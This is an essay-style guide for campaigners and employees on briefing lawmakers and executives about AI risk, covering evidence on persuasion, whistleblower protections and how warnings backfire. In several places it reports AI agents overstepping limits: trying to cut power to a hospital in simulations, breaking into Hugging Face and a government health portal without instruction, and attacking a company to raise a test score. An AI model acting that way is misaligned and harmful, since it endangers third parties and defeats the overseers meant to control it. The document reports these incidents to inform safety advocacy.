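García Martínez kept writing to parliamentarians who had not replied. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. When Akash had finished his consultation response, he wrote to everyone he had met, and he sent personal messages after the best meetings. Only a minority sent him further questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work on proposals, but he believes most of the impact came from these people.

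The staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez had met supported it. ControlAI's Canadian campaign has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 now publicly support a Canadian statement (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*).

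The one-in-three figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. Dividing the 100 British supporters by the 126 briefings that parliamentarians attended gives 79%, which is also not a valid success rate, since some supporters may have signed because of a colleague.

García Martínez concludes that a few discouraging comments are not enough reason for a campaign to change its core message. Even if a third of listeners would sign, there is a 13% chance that the first five all refuse, though only about a 2% chance that the first ten do. A listener's prediction about what other people will sign is weaker evidence than the listener's own refusal.

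However, she also demands more evidence before changing a message she cares about than before changing a minor one. A campaigner who does this can end up dismissing every sign of failure. It is safer to decide beforehand how many refusals would justify changing the message. Campaigns that persisted and failed are less likely to publish their lessons, so persistence probably looks more successful than it is.

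### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments that together involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. For the experiment on policy, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and the other mayors served as a control group. A local instructor spent 30 minutes presenting the research and an example letter, then took questions for 15. The mayors who attended took home a printed summary. Only 37.9% of those invited came.

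Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. About 32% of the municipalities in the control group did. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points. They compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the difference to the mayors who attended. Comparing attendees with non-attendees could have overstated the effect, because the keenest mayors might have sent reminders anyway. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small. Being invited raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points, since most of the invited mayors didn't attend.

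Tax officials in the invited group also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information had spread within their municipalities. The printed summary may have helped it spread, which is another reason to leave one after a briefing.

The second experiment tested how 764 officials, most of them mayors, responded to research on programmes for young children. On average they moved their estimates towards the results, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials gave more weight to good news.

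Reminder letters are cheap and have few opponents, and a mayor can introduce them without asking a legislature. Several randomised trials had shown that they work, while no such trials exist for rules on frontier AI. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research would have worked just as well. The result is some reason to hope that a 45-minute briefing can persuade listeners to do something small within their power, but it is little evidence of whether a briefing could help get a law past a hostile industry.

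### Briefing a company's own leaders

A chief executive can change a release date tomorrow, so an employee can ask for something more specific than a campaigner can. The employee also needs a record. Two people at OpenAI warned executives about poor monitoring and got a reply about the schedule. To make such a reply harder to give, a warning should contain a claim that somebody can check, the decision it affects, a date and a request for a written answer. An engineer at the invented company Merrow might write to the chief executive:

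> In 1,000 simulated runs, the agent tried to cut power to a hospital 20 times. Operators stopped every attempt, but we have not tested them on a night shift, when one person watches four grids. On 1 March you will decide whether to release the agent to every customer or to a few grids first. I recommend a few grids. Could you reply by 20 February with your decision, your reasons and the test result that would change your mind? I will file your answer with the release documents.

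The chief executive may have good reasons to disagree, and a written answer protects an executive who took the warning seriously. If company lawyers object because a court could later obtain the document, the engineer can record who refused to answer and when. At companies that signed the White House accord, the engineer can also ask for a copy to go to the independent board committee that the accord recommends.

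### Reporting outside the company

An employee whose warning gets no answer may want to tell a regulator, but American law offers limited protection for doing so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal law protecting people who report a serious public danger covers only government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. Running the July tests may not have been illegal, so it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government about them beforehand.

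California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report a danger, but Sayidali and colleagues object that the danger has to meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law itself, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem by chance would have to rely on other laws.

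British law is broader in that it protects workers who reasonably believe somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But it sets stricter conditions for going to the press. The European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act.

Several American bills would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another bill in October, for people who report wrongdoing at companies that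 the Federal Trade Commission oversees. An employee should check which of these bills have become law, and talk to a lawyer before sending anything outside the company.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

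### Signs of effect, from weak to strong

| Sign | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Polite interest | An aide thanks the briefer for a fascinating meeting | Aides are polite to nearly everyone |
| A changed estimate | A minister raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 4% | The minister may still make the same decision |
| A public statement | An MP signs a letter | Signing is cheap, and the MP may have agreed already |
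| A rule or budget | A ministry orders companies to report near misses and hires inspectors | Officials may have planned it before the briefing |
| A costly delay | A company postpones a release and loses customers to a rival | The product may not have been ready |

Akash and García Martínez both warn against taking politeness as a sign that a briefing worked, and look instead for action, such as an introduction to a colleague. A changed risk estimate is better evidence that the listener understood, but a company in a race may believe the risk is much higher and still rush.

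In Britain, politicians' public calls for a superintelligence ban have not led to one. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach. Legislators have proposed bans in Britain and the United States (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but a bill has no legal force until a legislature passes it. ControlAI has been good at getting politicians to speak out, but it has not yet obtained the law it wants.

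The table ranks the signs by how strongly each one shows that a decision-maker took the risk seriously, not by how much good it does. A rule that binds every company may prevent more accidents than one company's delay, and a delay is wasted if it makes nothing safer.

A campaign could also measure how much difference its briefings make. If it plans to approach 100 legislators, it can put them in random order, invite the first 50 now and the rest in six months, and compare the two groups just before the second round. The first group should include everyone who was invited, even those who declined. With groups of this size, the campaign would probably notice if the share who spoke publicly about AI accidents rose from 10% to 33%, but not if it rose to 15%. The comparison would underestimate the effect if the first group persuaded the second, as ControlAI's supporters seem to have done with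 their colleagues.

### A record sheet

Before the meeting, the briefer should write down what would count as success and by when. In an invented example, a briefer asks an energy minister on 3 March to order grid companies to report every attempt by an AI agent to disconnect a hospital, even if an operator stops it. The minister already has the power to issue this order. The briefer will count the meeting as a success if the minister does so by 1 September.

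| | 2 March | 10 March | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's estimate of the chance that an AI agent causes a serious blackout within a year | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance above which the minister would order reports | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Public position | None | None | Praised "responsible AI" in a speech |
| Rule or budget | None | None | None, and nobody is drafting one |
| Other events since the last entry | None | None | An AI fault caused a small blackout abroad in June |

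The minister's estimate rose fourfold, but the minister's threshold rose too, so the new estimate still didn't justify an order. By the standard set in March, the briefing failed, though a briefer who recorded only the first row would think the meeting had gone very well. The speech doesn't change that result, and the blackout abroad may have prompted the speech.

The briefer should now ask why the threshold moved. Officials may have told the minister that reporting would be expensive, in which case a cheaper version of the order might succeed. If the minister can't give a reason, more evidence about the danger is unlikely to help. Many ministers will refuse to give a percentage. An adviser may be willing to give one instead, or the briefer can ask the minister what they would have to see before issuing the order, and write down the answer.

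An order issued in August would not prove that the briefing worked either, if officials had started drafting it in January. If the minister's engineers show that the agents cannot disconnect a hospital without a physical key, the minister is right to refuse, and the briefer should revise the risk estimate.

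## How risk warnings backfire

A warning can backfire if the listener responds by speeding up AI development, disbelieving later warnings, or deciding that somebody else has solved the problem. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly in fields other than AI. The rest are supported by only a few cases or are only reasonable fears.

### Danger that sounds like power

A minister who hears that AI could overwhelm humanity may conclude that it could also be used to defeat an enemy. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They based this warning on argument and did not measure either effect.

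Warnings about AI have drawn people into building it. In February 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but alarm about AI also led to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because its pace worried them and then built a competitor.

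Governments can react the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They concluded that America had to stop China from building it first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. When the Trump administration published a plan in 2025 that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

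It is hard to say how much of this the safety warnings caused. Transformer also shows companies using fear of China to win defence contracts and fight regulation, which they would probably have done without the warnings. The article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument.

When a listener wants to race, a briefer can respond by appealing to the listener's own goals. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war more likely, because a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first. The winner might also lose control of what it built. They think each country would hold back if it trusted the other, which is a reason to ask for ways to verify what rivals are doing. It also helps to describe a failure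 of control, such as agents attacking a company to get a better test score, because military leaders don't want weapons that behave that way.

### GPT-2 and the fear of false alarms

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". People often remember OpenAI as having called the model "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in the article.

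Many language researchers immediately criticised OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reports their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. When the full model came out nine months later without any obvious harm, the critics seemed to have been right.

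Seven years later the GPT-2 episode counted against a better-supported warning. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeated the phrase "too dangerous to release" but explained why the evidence was stronger this time. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. In one test it produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two. About two months later Anthropic released the model with extra safeguards. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, and summed up their method as "scare, hype, release".

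Anthropic had given more than 50 organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws. If they fixed the worst ones, the warning was partly responsible for the quiet that followed. Marcus's formula leaves out this possibility by counting a temporary delay as proof that the danger was invented.

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so research on tornadoes gives some idea of how much false alarms matter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004. It estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a likely reason in a regional survey. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate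 trusted the weather service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) casts doubt on this. Across four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-east, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The surveys relied on what people said they did. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths instead, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis missed. False alarms probably do some damage, but nobody knows how much.

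Americans do not seem tired of AI warnings yet. In an autumn 2026 poll, 64% said AI was moving too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that this worry had grown. Real incidents may have sustained it.

The best protection is to attach a probability and a date to a warning. If someone gives ten independent warnings of a 10% risk and every probability is correct, there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten events happens. Without the numbers, that looks like ten false alarms. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people who saw probabilities understood the danger better, and trusted the warning more, than people who saw only an outline on a map.

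### Suspicion of self-interest

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for profit, but they disagree about how the exaggeration helps the companies. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms and helps companies escape regulation (*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*). Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. He accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*).

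The same warnings can hardly serve both purposes well, although different companies may want different things. Neither critic has produced evidence of a plan. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret meeting is unlikely and suggests that executives simply noticed that the story worked.

The usual reply to the claim that risk warnings are marketing is that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring did so in private emails, which would not work as advertising. Marcus (2026) scorns Anthropic's warnings, but in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, he took those emails seriously enough to call for new management.

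Not everyone accepts this reply. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) dismisses even Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as "criti-hype", or criticism that advertises its target's power. Academics can also gain attention, grants and book sales from a frightening claim, and even people with no stake can be wrong.

A speaker's motives affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. In an invented example, a listener puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 10%. A company that likes publicity would warn 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14%. An employee who would lose a job by speaking might warn 20% of the time if the system were dangerous and 2% if it were safe, so that warning should raise the estimate to about 53%. A warning that harms the speaker therefore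 deserves more attention than one that benefits the speaker. Briefers should say who funds them before anybody asks.

### AI risk as a party badge

In September 2026 a memo circulated in the White House attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable giving and has long funded AI safety research. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". It also named Anthropic's Dario Amodei as one of the movement's founders, though Amodei says he is not a member. Basu reports that Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

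A politician's dislike of a messenger can change faster than a briefer might expect. Within days of this hostility, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's man of the moment* that Amodei had dined privately with Trump, and Amodei then signed the White House accord.

Polls show a partisan gap on some questions about AI but not others. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found no gap in general concern. A few days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap in how serious people thought the risks were. *Trump and AI* (2026), which asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first, found a small gap. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),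 from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a moderate one.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% |
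| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |

These polls used different questions, so together they do not show a trend. They suggest that voters disagree much more about Trump and how alarming AI is than about whether they want rules. It is unclear whether warnings caused the gap or Republicans were following their president.

A briefer meeting a legislator whose party has turned against "doomers" should therefore start with the rule and leave out the label. Bringing a supporter from each party helps. The briefer should also avoid quoting one party's politicians against the other's, since the Danish councillors misread even simple figures that contradicted their politics.

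### One bad number

In 2007 a long IPCC report on climate change included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report and was badly wrong. After the IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010, opponents used it to attack climate science as a whole, although the report's main conclusions did not depend on it.

AI warnings contain figures that are just as easy to attack. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a blog post by a writer sympathetic to him, calls the forecast too aggressive and reports that it annoyed the Trump administration. The post also omits "entry-level", which makes the prediction sound bolder than it was.

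Claims about Mythos also went beyond the evidence, which was about hacking. Small (2026) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warning that it could enable biological and chemical weapons and "novel weapons we can't even envision". *Against credulous AI hype*, on a forum for effective altruists, criticises a podcaster for suggesting that such a model would make future systems harder to contain, although defenders can use the model too.

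Nobody has measured how much one exaggerated AI figure damages the credibility of the rest of a briefing, but guarding against the problem takes little effort. Before sending the briefing, the briefer can ask an opponent, or a colleague playing one, to attack its weakest number. The briefer can also remove any figure that isn't needed to support the request. If a mistake gets through, the briefer should correct it before somebody else finds it.

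### A promise that ends the discussion

A warning may alarm a government into accepting the first remedy offered. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Kayser-Bril notes that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Sacks reacted similarly to the White House accord.

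Experiments on environmental policy suggest that this relief is real. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes run by companies. Even modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. That is a reason to watch the accord closely, since it covers most of the leading American developers.

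American voters do not seem to regard AI as a solved problem. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports a June 2026 poll in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review process, days after Trump asked companies to submit models for voluntary review. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, favours regulation. Navigator Research published its own poll three weeks after the accord. Neither poll shows what legislators think or how many voters had heard of the voluntary measures.

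In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann and colleagues found that offering people a minor green-energy measure reduced their support for a carbon tax. They could remove this effect by explaining how small the measure's impact was and how little the tax would cost. Likewise, a briefer can welcome a company's pledge and say in the next sentence what it leaves undone.

### Details that help an attacker

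In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo, which a journalist found on a computer in Kabul, that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. The warnings had given al-Qaeda the idea, though no evidence has emerged that it built a working weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls true information that can cause harm or help somebody cause it an "information hazard".

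Briefings about AI accidents are usually less dangerous, because a minister doesn't need to know which commands an agent used. Briefing the people who have to repair the damage is harder, because they may need those details. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it also published a tool for detecting the model's writing, and acknowledged that publishing it would help some people evade detection.

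Secrecy also has drawbacks. It prevents outsiders from checking a danger for themselves, which was much of the complaint about GPT-2. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limiting powerful models to a few organisations can give those organisations too much control. Computer security researchers have a reasonable compromise. They tell the software's owner exactly how an attack works, tell everyone else what it could do, and publish the method after the owner has had time to fix the flaw.

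### Which dangers have the best evidence

The table runs from the best-supported danger to the worst.

| Danger | Evidence | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced relief | Experiments with voters, activists and officials, though not about AI | "The companies have already signed something" |
| False alarms | More tornado deaths where false alarms were common, though surveys disagree | The listener brings up GPT-2 |
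| Party identity | Partisan attacks and a gap in some polls, with an uncertain cause | All the supporters come from one party |
| Suspected self-interest | Many public accusations, but only focus groups to suggest that they change minds | The listener asks who pays the briefer |
| Danger heard as power | Accounts of officials' thinking, with no measurement | The first question is who is ahead |
| Overclaiming | Individual cases | Every reply quotes the same figure |
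| Harmful details | A terrorist's memo, and no known case from a briefing on AI accidents | The listener wants the method, not the consequences |

Reporters have documented critics citing GPT-2 to dismiss later warnings, as well as the charges of self-interest and the attacks on Amodei. Some people fear that these reactions made companies or governments more careless about accidents, but there is still little evidence that they did.

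### Whether to say nothing

Giving a warning that might backfire can still be safer than staying silent. Suppose a company's next release carries a 5% risk of a serious accident. A warning has a 20% chance of persuading the company to remove the danger, a 10% chance of making it hurry and double the risk, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected risk after the warning is 4.5%, slightly lower than without it. Silence would be better only if the warning were more likely to double the risk than to remove it.

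That could be true of some listeners. An official who has already asked for an AI weapons programme may be the wrong person to tell about a powerful new capability. But most governments would hear about AI's power anyway, because companies advertise it every day, so silence would only keep them from hearing about the risk of losing control.

The tornado research does not support staying silent either. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so forecasters could not save lives by cutting false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. More accurate warnings would help, as they would with AI. A briefer has good reason to leave out a method of attack or an unchecked claim, but neither is a reason to withhold the whole warning.

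### A briefing paragraph, before and after

Suppose a campaigner wants an American senator to support a law on reporting break-ins by AI agents, and drafts this:

> AI agents will bring down the electricity grid within a year (a). The head of Anthropic himself says there is a 25% chance that AI will wipe out humanity (b). Whoever masters this technology will control the century, and China is close behind (c). Only Republicans still call the danger a hoax (d). In July, agents broke into the company Hugging Face, using the commands listed in the annex (e). Fortunately, the leading companies have now agreed to outside audits (f).

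- (a) The prediction has a deadline but no source or probability. If the grid is still working next year, opponents will quote it as a false alarm.
- (b) Amodei's range was 10% to 25%, and the draft gives only the top. It also relies on an executive whose motives the senator may doubt, for a request that does not depend on extinction.
- (c) This is an argument for going faster.
- (d) Most Republicans want more regulation, so the sentence is unfair as well as insulting to possible allies.
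- (e) The senator does not need the commands, and somebody may forward the annex.
- (f) The senator may conclude that the problem is solved. The draft never mentions the law.

A better version would be:

> Please support a law requiring AI developers to tell the government within 15 days of discovering that one of their agents has broken into somebody else's computers, even if nobody is hurt. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test, without being told to. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health portal, and the government did not hear about it until September. The damage in Australia was slight. Nobody knows how often agents do this. Six American companies have since promised outside audits, which is useful, but the auditors will report to the companies' boards. The law should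 also cover foreign developers that sell here. We can give technical details to the officials responsible for repairs. We list our funders below.
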